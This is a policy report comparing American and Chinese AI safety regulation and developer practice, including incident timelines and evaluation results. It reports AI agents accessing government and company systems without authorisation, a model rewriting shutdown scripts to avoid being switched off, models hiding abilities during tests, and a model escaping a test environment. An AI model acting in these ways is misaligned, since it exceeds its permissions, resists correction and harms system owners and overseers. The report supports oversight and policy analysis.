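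Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, said regular professional testing was urgently needed to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components and to assess the strength of safety guardrails, according to CCTV News. In the same report, Li Yangchun, of a research institute for cyberspace studies, described a three-part system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. So far, the verification and spot checks are not compulsory for severe risks. If they were, the system would be stronger than the White House accord's private audits.

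### The promised AI law

Chinese officials have promised a general AI law for years. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan dropped it. The 2026 plan, published on 11 May, refers more vaguely to accelerating "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in the National Law Review. An official in the legislature's research office had already discussed the approach in a journal article, which MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) interpreted as a sign of new priorities within existing policy.

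At the end of July the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, said the agency would speed up an "AI law", according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. He also promised stronger risk monitoring, but the effects he named were on the economy, jobs and incomes. In August a foreign ministry official, Sun Xiaobo, made a weaker statement, telling a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported.

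In the most recent statement, made on 3 November after the October guidelines, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said China would speed up a "basic, comprehensive" AI law, together with legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. She also promised safety standards covering AI's whole life cycle, but gave no date for the law or the standards. If "whole life cycle" is meant literally, the standards would cover training and internal use, which the filing rules do not. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported her remarks, noted that China still had no national AI statute.

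Local governments are legislating on AI first. In October, *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in Xinhua's magazine Outlook, described local AI laws as scouting the way for national safety regulation. But the titles of the draft regulations that Xiamen and Hangzhou published in July suggest that their purpose is to promote the AI industry.

### What ministries have done since 9 October

The October guidelines called for systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Two months later, there is little public evidence that any ministry has built such a system or announced who will run it.

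Wang's news conference is the closest thing to a follow-up. She spoke about laws and standards, but the main news was the NDRC's plan to extend AI Plus through 2030, which led China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). On 26 November the National Data Administration asked for comments on draft data rules meant to help AI companies innovate. The draft would forbid those companies from violating privacy, trade secrets or copyright, according to Caiwen (2026). On 6 December the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau published a notice on keeping generative AI safe, which Cailian Press (2026) carried under a headline about shared responsibility. None of these creates a monitoring system for AI.

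Two months is a short time for this kind of work. Chinese ministries often prepare a system long before they announce it, and security agencies may never announce theirs. The government has made similar promises for a year, which is a better reason for doubt than two months of silence. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026), from a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, notes that the NDRC's annual report in March already called for "accelerating the construction of an AI safety risk prevention and control framework".

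Some useful work was under way before the guidelines. In July the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models, although Richard Chen (2026) described its targets in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* as problems such as data leaks and invented answers. The same month, TC260's secretariat circulated a draft standard for sorting AI applications by security risk, which Mok (2026) summarised in *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications*. A warning system would need a scale of this kind to set the threshold for warnings.

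### Whether the rules reach severe risk

Sceptics say that China's binding rules mostly protect political and social order, and that its guidance on severe risk is voluntary. The documents largely support this view. Services must file if they could sway public opinion, and the first group of tests concerns socialist values.

The draft revision of the measures on internet information services follows the same pattern. The measures date from 2000, and the revision would require every online information service to get approval from the telecoms authority. The text published by Xinhua lists nine kinds of banned content, starting with opposition to the constitution's basic principles and incitement to subversion. The sixth item comes closest to covering weapons. It bans teaching criminal methods and making or trading prohibited goods, along with pornography and gambling.

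The political rules also have other uses. The ban on teaching criminal methods could cover a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb. Keyword filters, user identification and records of users' questions would help the police find someone trying to build one. These controls work against misuse by the public but have little effect on a model that misbehaves inside a company.

Others reply that the sceptics underestimate how fast Beijing could change what its regulators check for. The CAC can already hold back a model, it has a network of provincial offices, and companies are used to obeying it. TC260 wrote both the standard that officials use for filings and the framework that describes models resisting shutdown, so adding a danger from the framework to the standard would not need a new law. An American regulator would need Congress to grant it the same power.

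China has regulated AI quickly before. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 prompted the CAC to publish draft rules the following April. The interim measures took effect in mid-August, less than nine months after the release.

The current five-year plan makes this approach official by calling for "trigger-based regulation", which a legal scholar in DigiChina's *Forum* explains as letting innovation go ahead and stepping in quickly when a concrete risk appears. On this reading, the lack of binding rules on severe risk is a choice about timing. The draft revision gives that view some support, because it has a new section on AI services that would strengthen the response to "larger" AI safety risks, according to Yicai's summary (2026). As a State Council regulation, the revision would outrank the interim measures.

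The reply is persuasive about regulators' legal power but less so about their technical ability. Provincial officials can tell whether a chatbot has insulted a national hero, but finding out whether it could guide a novice through making a pathogen takes biologists, secure laboratories and weeks of work. Wang Zhiwei has said that even testing of ordinary guardrails is inadequate. A model that hides its abilities during tests, as TC260 says some do, could still pass a longer questionnaire. The filing also comes just before public launch, so it would catch misuse by customers but miss a model that escaped during training.

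For now, the sceptics describe the rules more accurately, though the others may be right about what would happen after a scare. Chatbots were an easy test of fast regulation because an offensive answer in the spring of 2023 did no lasting damage while officials were still drafting rules. If regulators wait for a trigger before acting on severe risks, the trigger would need to come before the harm.

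The clearest evidence to help settle the dispute would be a case in which the CAC refused or suspended a model because of what it could do with a virus or a computer network, rather than what it said about politics. Such a case could easily stay hidden, because the CAC publishes only the services that complete a filing. A change in the written rules would be easier to see. If the next version of the national standard gave weapons and loss of control their own compulsory tests, with pass marks far above 90%, what is now advice would become a condition of launch. If a rule also required an assessment before internal use or the release of weights, the approval system would cover stages it currently does not. The final text of the internet services regulation may give the first indication, depending on what it counts as a "larger" risk and whether a company that has not launched anything has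 to respond to one.

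## What happens under each system after an AI agent causes harm

In June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model got into an Australian government health portal without permission. This was the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the model had seen patient records, so the direct harm was probably small. The public dates make it possible to work out what each country's rules would have required. No rule in the United States, China or Australia appears to have obliged OpenAI to tell the Australians.

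### The OpenAI agent in Australia

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figure, gained access to non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, and kept looking there. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and the agency Services Australia runs the portal.

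In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them. The dates below are in Australian time. It was 18 June in California when the intrusion happened.

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
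| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government publishes the terms of a review | 97 |

OpenAI noticed nothing for almost two-thirds of the 83 days before the email. It found the intrusion only because its agents had also hacked Hugging Face, an American technology firm, which led OpenAI to search records of older training and testing.

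The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI's security team knew about the intrusion while Services Australia did not. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

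He is probably right, but partial information can mislead. In its September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or similar keys). Less than three weeks later, its public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learnt more in between, but an agency that relied on the email could reasonably have decided not to change its passwords.

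The Australian government also lost time, because OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public and nobody read the message for a day and a half. The news then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. A legal reporting deadline for companies would not have prevented these delays unless the government had also set up a place to report to, with staff on duty.

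OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation. The details varied a lot between the four bodies it named. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the data they did download appears to have been public. It is unclear how much of the Victorian health department's data outsiders were supposed to see. Anyone drafting a reporting rule would have to decide whether failed attempts must be reported.

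### What Australia did next

OpenAI promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and to review its agents' testing back to November 2025. It also offered money for cyber defences and a local response task force. These promises were voluntary. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring such reports. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, notes that both companies acknowledged they currently decide whether to notify.

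Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 10 November that Australia would make AI incident reporting mandatory and set up an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. His government plans to introduce the bill in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation behind the reporting duty, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving agents.

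The review also suggested a new criminal offence of "failure to prevent", which a company would commit if it developed a model that did harm and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Hacking laws usually require intent, and OpenAI has said it did not intend the intrusion. When a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly.

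The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the review. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether current offences and penalties were enough to deter incidents like this one. The government has published and accepted all 18 recommendations but kept the full report secret, so the public cannot read the reviewers' answer.

### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

The best-known Chinese case of the autumn involved a human attacker. ARTEX is an AI agent that automates security tests of computer networks. A Chinese developer who uses the name Autumn-27 released it in 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub. It has no language model of its own and connects to other companies' models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek.

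Attacks on South Korean banks that began in late September exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more financial institutions, Smalley (2026) reported on 6 October in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. The next day the American security firm CrowdStrike said the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used ARTEX and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. CrowdStrike also linked the attacker to two Chinese models and xAI's Grok 4.6, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. Headlines called the attack Chinese, but by CrowdStrike's account it also relied on American products.

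On 8 October Autumn-27 announced that ARTEX would become closed source, with no more public versions or support, because people had misused it. The developer also disclaimed responsibility for illegal use, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The GitHub page then disappeared, but copies that people had already downloaded would still work.

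The same day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking. This appears to be the only public response from Chinese officials. Chinese authorities have announced no arrest, investigation or order against the developer, and Autumn-27 seems to have closed the project without instructions from them.

The police may be investigating quietly. They wouldn't need a new AI rule, since China's criminal law already covers hacking from Chinese soil and supplying tools made for it. But ARTEX also had a legitimate purpose, so a case against its developer would be harder than one against the hacker.

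ARTEX shows little about how Beijing would treat a leading laboratory whose model broke into someone else's system without being told to. No Chinese company has publicly reported an incident like OpenAI's, so the best available test is to apply both countries' rules to the facts of the Australian case.

### The Australian facts under four sets of rules

| Rules | Does the event count? | Who must be told, and by when? | Must the public be told? | Who could order the system stopped? |
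| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Yes, but the companies signed it three months later | The company's own board; no deadline | No | Nobody outside the company |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because nobody was injured | If it counted, the state's emergency office, within 15 days | No, apart from anonymised yearly summaries | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Probably not, and the law starts in January 2027 | If it counted, a state oversight office, within 72 hours | No | Nobody under this law |
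| China's incident reporting rules | Not in Australia; in China, only if serious enough | Chinese officials, within one to four hours | No | Officials can suspend a public service; their power over an internal model is less clear |

The accord describes the event most closely, because its signatories promised to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. They did so six days after Albanese revealed the Australian breach. OpenAI would now have to tell its own directors about a similar intrusion, but not the owner of the affected system. The Super Intelligence Force's later instruction to report incidents would not help a foreign victim either, because those reports go to the US government.

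SB 53 was in force in June, and nothing in its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires the harm to occur in California. The obstacle is severity. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

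The intrusion was arguably a loss of control, but it injured nobody. The fourth kind might apply if the model had hidden its actions from OpenAI, but the company has not described any such concealment. The 15-day period therefore probably never began. If it had begun on 12 August, it would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. Even then, the law would have required OpenAI to report to California's government, not Australia's.

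California's attorney general might have had another way to act, because the state can sue a company that breaks its own safety framework. A lawsuit would have depended on whether OpenAI's framework included a promise to keep such a model away from outside systems, and on how precise that promise was.

New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed on 15 August, 26 days before the email. But the RAISE Act was not yet in force, and its amended definition of an incident closely follows California's. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 came closer to covering a case like this, because it included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if the event gave clear evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Lawyers could have argued about whether an incident involving one statistics portal met that standard, but the amended text leaves much less room for argument.

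China has the shortest reporting deadlines. The CAC's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, issued in September 2025, took effect that November. Operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious incident within one hour, central government bodies within two, and most other network operators within four. Operators must also send a fuller account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. That account would help with errors like the one in OpenAI's first email.

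These measures cover networks and online services inside China, so they would not apply to a portal in Australia. If a Chinese company's internal model instead entered a Chinese province's health statistics portal, the duty to report would fall mainly on the province, as the operator of the damaged system. The measures don't clearly require the company to report what its model did to someone else's network.

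The province would also have to grade the incident first, because these deadlines apply only to incidents in the top three of four grades. A leak of more than one million people's personal data would qualify, as would direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). An intrusion that exposed internal files and aggregate statistics might not, unless officials considered the data important to the state.

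A four-hour deadline also does little if the operator doesn't know that anything happened. Services Australia learnt of its intrusion from the developer, twelve weeks late. In the Chinese version of the case, the province might also not know, and the company that knew would have no clear duty to report it.

If the Chinese company's model had instead broken into a system abroad, another rule could discourage the company from telling the victim. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities generally forbid passing details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A cautious legal department might therefore notify the maker but not the foreign government.

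### Stopping the system

Neither the accord nor the state laws let an official halt a model that has broken into someone else's computer. The suspension power proposed in the FRONTIER Act is for imminent catastrophic risks, so it would probably not have applied. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry covers safety incidents, but it is slow and could not have shut down a model in June.

Chinese officials have more options. They can suspend a public AI service, and the Cybersecurity Law lets them summon a company's leaders after an incident and require them to fix the problem. The suspension power doesn't cover internal models like OpenAI's. A Chinese company would probably still stop one if the CAC asked, while an American company could refuse and wait for a court order.

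This gives China an advantage once the authorities know about a problem. It would have made no difference for most of the Australian case, because no one at OpenAI recorded the intrusion until 54 days after it ended.

### What should trigger a report

The state laws require reporting after injury or catastrophe, and China's measures require it after damage to a network. Australia is considering a third approach, in which a company would report misaligned behaviour even if it caused little harm.

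For severe risks, an agent's behaviour is a more useful trigger than the harm it caused. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal to answer a question about skin creams has shown that it will cross boundaries, and a more capable successor might do so in a power grid. Albanese made a similar point when he called the direct effects minor but said they might be more serious in other areas.

If companies had to report every case of agent misbehavior, a regulator would receive so many reports that it would soon stop reading them. OpenAI said its retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and models often misbehave in tests, which are partly meant to reveal such behavior. A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gets into someone else's system without permission. It would have covered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, and probably left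 out the failed attempts at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The company would also have an obvious first person to tell, the owner of the system.

Such a rule would shorten only the delay between discovery and reporting. OpenAI could not have reported the incident in June because it did not discover it until August. A deadline that starts on discovery may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents, so the law needs to require monitoring as well as reporting. Australia's planned regulator would oversee security controls during development, which could include monitoring if the bill is specific enough.

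### How much of the record depends on the companies

The Medicare case is public because OpenAI searched its old records and then wrote to the agency. OpenAI did that search because of the Hugging Face incident, without which the Australian intrusion might still be unknown. Meta's incident that year began with a badly set-up test and also happened where outsiders see very little.

Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Sydney inquiry that the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites and would have informed the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Both claims may well be true, but nobody outside Anthropic had the records to check the first.

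The public list of incidents is mostly American, which matters when comparing the two countries. One explanation is that Chinese agents cause fewer incidents. Chinese developers have less computing power and may run fewer agents in training. Their models have also been some months behind the best American ones, so they may be less able to break into systems. This explanation is weakening as Chinese models improve, and Kimi K3's escape from a British test environment in August showed that a Chinese model can already get around restrictions.

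Another explanation is that Chinese companies have had similar incidents and not disclosed them. Reports under the CAC's measures go to officials, and neither the officials nor the company has to tell the public. The Korean hacks came to light through the banks, the Korean authorities and an American security firm, with no visible help from China. That fits this explanation, although a bank whose customers' data has been stolen is much more likely to notice than an agency whose statistics an agent has quietly read.

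The Australian case suggests that a short list of disclosed incidents proves little. If a Chinese laboratory's model had entered the same portal in June and the laboratory had said nothing, Services Australia would probably not have known. It would probably also not have known if the model had come from an American company that hadn't searched its old training runs the way OpenAI did. For now, a company may have no disclosed incidents because its models are safe or because it has not looked for any.

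## What American and Chinese developers do about severe risks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish far more about severe risks than Chinese developers do. They started before any American law required it, which is the best evidence that self-governance can produce safety work. However, they have since weakened the promises that would burden them most. Chinese developers published very little on severe risks until autumn 2026, when several of them took new precautions within a few months.

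Most of what happens inside a laboratory is hidden, but outsiders can check whether a developer has done four things:

- published a framework with thresholds for severe risk
- released test results with its models
- let outsiders test a model before release
- said what would make it delay or withhold one

The table relies mainly on two sources. The *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) comes from a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It covers evidence up to 3 June and does not include Moonshot. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, describes what Chinese companies have done more recently.

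| Developer | Framework with thresholds | Test results | Outside testing | Stated condition for holding back a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Yes, the most detailed | Yes | Limited | Will consider a pause, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, on the widest range of risks | Yes, but finished after broad internal use | Yes, but adjustable if competitors do less |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes, in less detail | Yes, with some paid evaluators | Earlier pledge to pause in effect dropped |
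| DeepSeek | None | Outside assessment in November | The same assessment, apparently after release | None known |
| Alibaba | None | Some, on misbehaviour | None known | None known, but keeps its strongest model closed |
| Moonshot | None known | Some, on hacking | By British and American government institutes, after launch | None known |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Little | None known before release | None known, but released GLM-5.3's weights in stages |

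### Frameworks and pledges to pause

A company's safety framework sets thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must add protections. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs stronger safeguards before anyone outside the company can use it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies with such frameworks, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company.

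The number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). American companies wrote many of these frameworks voluntarily, since California's law took effect only in January 2026. Companies probably added some of the later detail because of legal requirements, as the Future of Life Institute found them expanding their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

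The institute's reviewers found few numerical thresholds, so it is often unclear what test result would require a company to act. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes. xAI has thresholds but no procedure that links crossing one to a release decision.

Pledges to pause have become weaker. Anthropic once committed to pausing alone if necessary, but now promises only to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if rivals have lower standards, and Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a durable replacement.

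The companies argue in their defence that any developer that pauses alone will fall behind. That worry is reasonable, but it means their pledges are weakest under intense competition, when they are most needed.

Companies have sometimes been more cautious than their pledges require. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and later released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. According to the index, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Fable 5's suspension within days, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. The US government could therefore hold back some models in 2026, but under trade and national security powers rather than a safety law.

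### Earlier promises

American companies had a mixed record on voluntary commitments well before the White House accord. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the Biden White House obtained from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was slightly above half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft.

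The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed. A company with excellent security that disclosed nothing about it would score the same as a company with no security, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details. The zeros therefore show that the public could not check whether companies kept the promise, but they do not prove that companies broke it.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. Some signed the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, promising to publish frameworks for severe risks. By October 2025 none of them had fulfilled the commitments, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which called compliance patchy worldwide. A Chinese industry pledge went through a second round in 2025, and DeepSeek did not join it.

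### What the safety index measures

For the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk testing, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. Each company's overall score is the average of its six area grades, with an A worth 4.0.

| Company | Score | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
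| Meta | 1.32 | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F |

American companies scored higher on average, but xAI scored below two Chinese companies even though it operates under the same American rules as Anthropic. The reviewers saw no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Self-governance seems to produce serious safety work at companies whose leaders already want it, and much less at others.

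Not even the best companies had run a human uplift trial on their flagship models. These trials compare how well people manage a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and would provide some of the most direct evidence on whether it helps amateurs build weapons. No company scored above a D+ on preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The index has biases. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The institute that publishes the index campaigns for this position, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing. The grades also depend heavily on disclosure. Zhipu answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and the institute could not verify what companies told it.

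The reviewers received a guide to Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies only by American habits. They still concluded that the Chinese companies' grades mostly reflected the rules those companies work under rather than their own initiative. One reviewer called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity".

Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around July's World AI Conference, gave a similar account. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, while regulators concentrated on political content and information security. If both observations are right, the laboratories did what the state asked, which until recently included little testing for severe risks.

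### What changed in China in the autumn

Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently all Chinese, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. This figure probably overstates how much developers neglected safety reporting, since many of the models may have been too small or specialised to pose a severe risk. Still, it shows how unusual the next few months were.

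On 4 November Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model and promised to publish system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. The 81-page card that followed included outside evaluations of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company, according to Thorbecke. Chang (2026) reported in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent had also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for attacks.

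Moonshot reduced its newest model's hacking ability in October, and Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. It is unclear whether Alibaba kept that version closed for safety, because companies also keep their best models closed to make money from them.

These steps came soon after China released a new version of its AI safety framework, and Chinese regulators had begun to mention loss of control and biological risks. State pressure may therefore have worked without a binding rule. But Chinese developers had also seen foreign governments test their models and American researchers warn of extinction. The companies haven't said which of these mattered most, and a few months is too short to know whether the new practices will last.

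State-backed institutions started earlier. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework in 2025 with two kinds of threshold. Crossing a "yellow line" calls for stronger protections and a restricted release, and crossing a "red line" means suspending development or deployment. No recent model crossed a red line in the laboratory's first tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's risk analysis in February.

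This framework states a condition for stopping more plainly than some American companies now do, but no Chinese company has to follow it. According to the newsletter ChinAI, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank, also invites companies to register models for safety tests and publishes results and certificates. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that the academy's earlier tests found most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking. The academy gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger unlikely in the near term.

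### Concordia AI's tests of Chinese models

Concordia AI also runs a platform that tracks severe risks across models. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control at 15 Chinese and foreign developers (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse were improving by May 2026, while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August the platform's risk indices rose severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may reflect new methods, because Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July.

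The most detailed public test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned it on terms clearer than any in the White House accord: the fee did not depend on the findings, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto them.

The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with practical laboratory problems.

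The behavioural tests were less reassuring. Without extra guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% when guardrails were on. Attacks that adapted to the model's defences lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the risk.

Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the guardrails, so the 40% figure is relevant to many private copies. But that figure may not predict behaviour in real use, because the model often recognised that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown experiments. Concordia AI tested the model only through an online interface, so the results also don't show what someone could do by retraining the weights.

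Much of the public evidence on severe risks from Chinese models comes from Concordia AI, which also offers consulting and helped write the Shanghai framework. Its findings may still be right, but a mistake in its methods could affect several of these sources at once.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has evaluated several Chinese models and publishes the results through its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of its tests have clear commercial and political aims. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared cost and market adoption as well as security, and presented censorship as a possible risk to American users. *Red Lines*, a report on Chinese AI and US national security, notes that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely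 than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions.

CAISI's findings on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 were more mixed. The model would help develop software exploits, and it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. But it seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other open Chinese models (NIST, 2026).

In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two experiments. In one, models tried to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. In the other, they tried to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

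| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 |

K3 was well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. A one-in-ten success rate may still be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If that rate held and attempts were independent, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one success. But the estimate rests on a single success, and the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

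The institutes tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets versions with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

### Kimi K3 and the argument over open weights

Moonshot introduced K3 in mid-July and promised to release its weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, it was the world's largest open model, according to Chen and Gu. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing power and the company stopped taking new subscriptions, Scientific American reported. Releasing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, so Moonshot had a business reason to do so as well as a public-spirited one.

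Chinese developers justify open weights partly on security grounds, arguing that defenders can inspect and adapt the models. Their best example comes from Hugging Face, an American firm that OpenAI's agents hacked in July. Its staff first tried to analyse the malicious code with commercial American models, but safety restrictions blocked the requests, so they used GLM-5.2 (Hall, 2026, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*). Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubted American restrictions could stop capable models from spreading and questioned leaving the most powerful ones to a few companies.

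Hugging Face's experience is good evidence that overcautious safeguards can hurt defenders. It is weaker evidence for releasing weights to everyone, because a closed developer could give vetted security teams a less restricted version of its model. Some already do, although a Cambridge researcher told Hall that academics who study attacks find this access much harder to get.

Critics of openness share TC260's worries that users can remove a model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. The developer of a closed model can cut off users who misuse it. Because of the risks of openness, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends opening models in tiers, with each step depending on evidence that the developer has reduced the risks. Some critics also have commercial interests. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, warned that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI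 communism".

Openness also makes it riskier to rely on China being behind. According to the British institute's analysis, summarised in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrank in 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a closed developer, but the institute did the analysis. A delay of several months still gives defenders some time to repair flaws.

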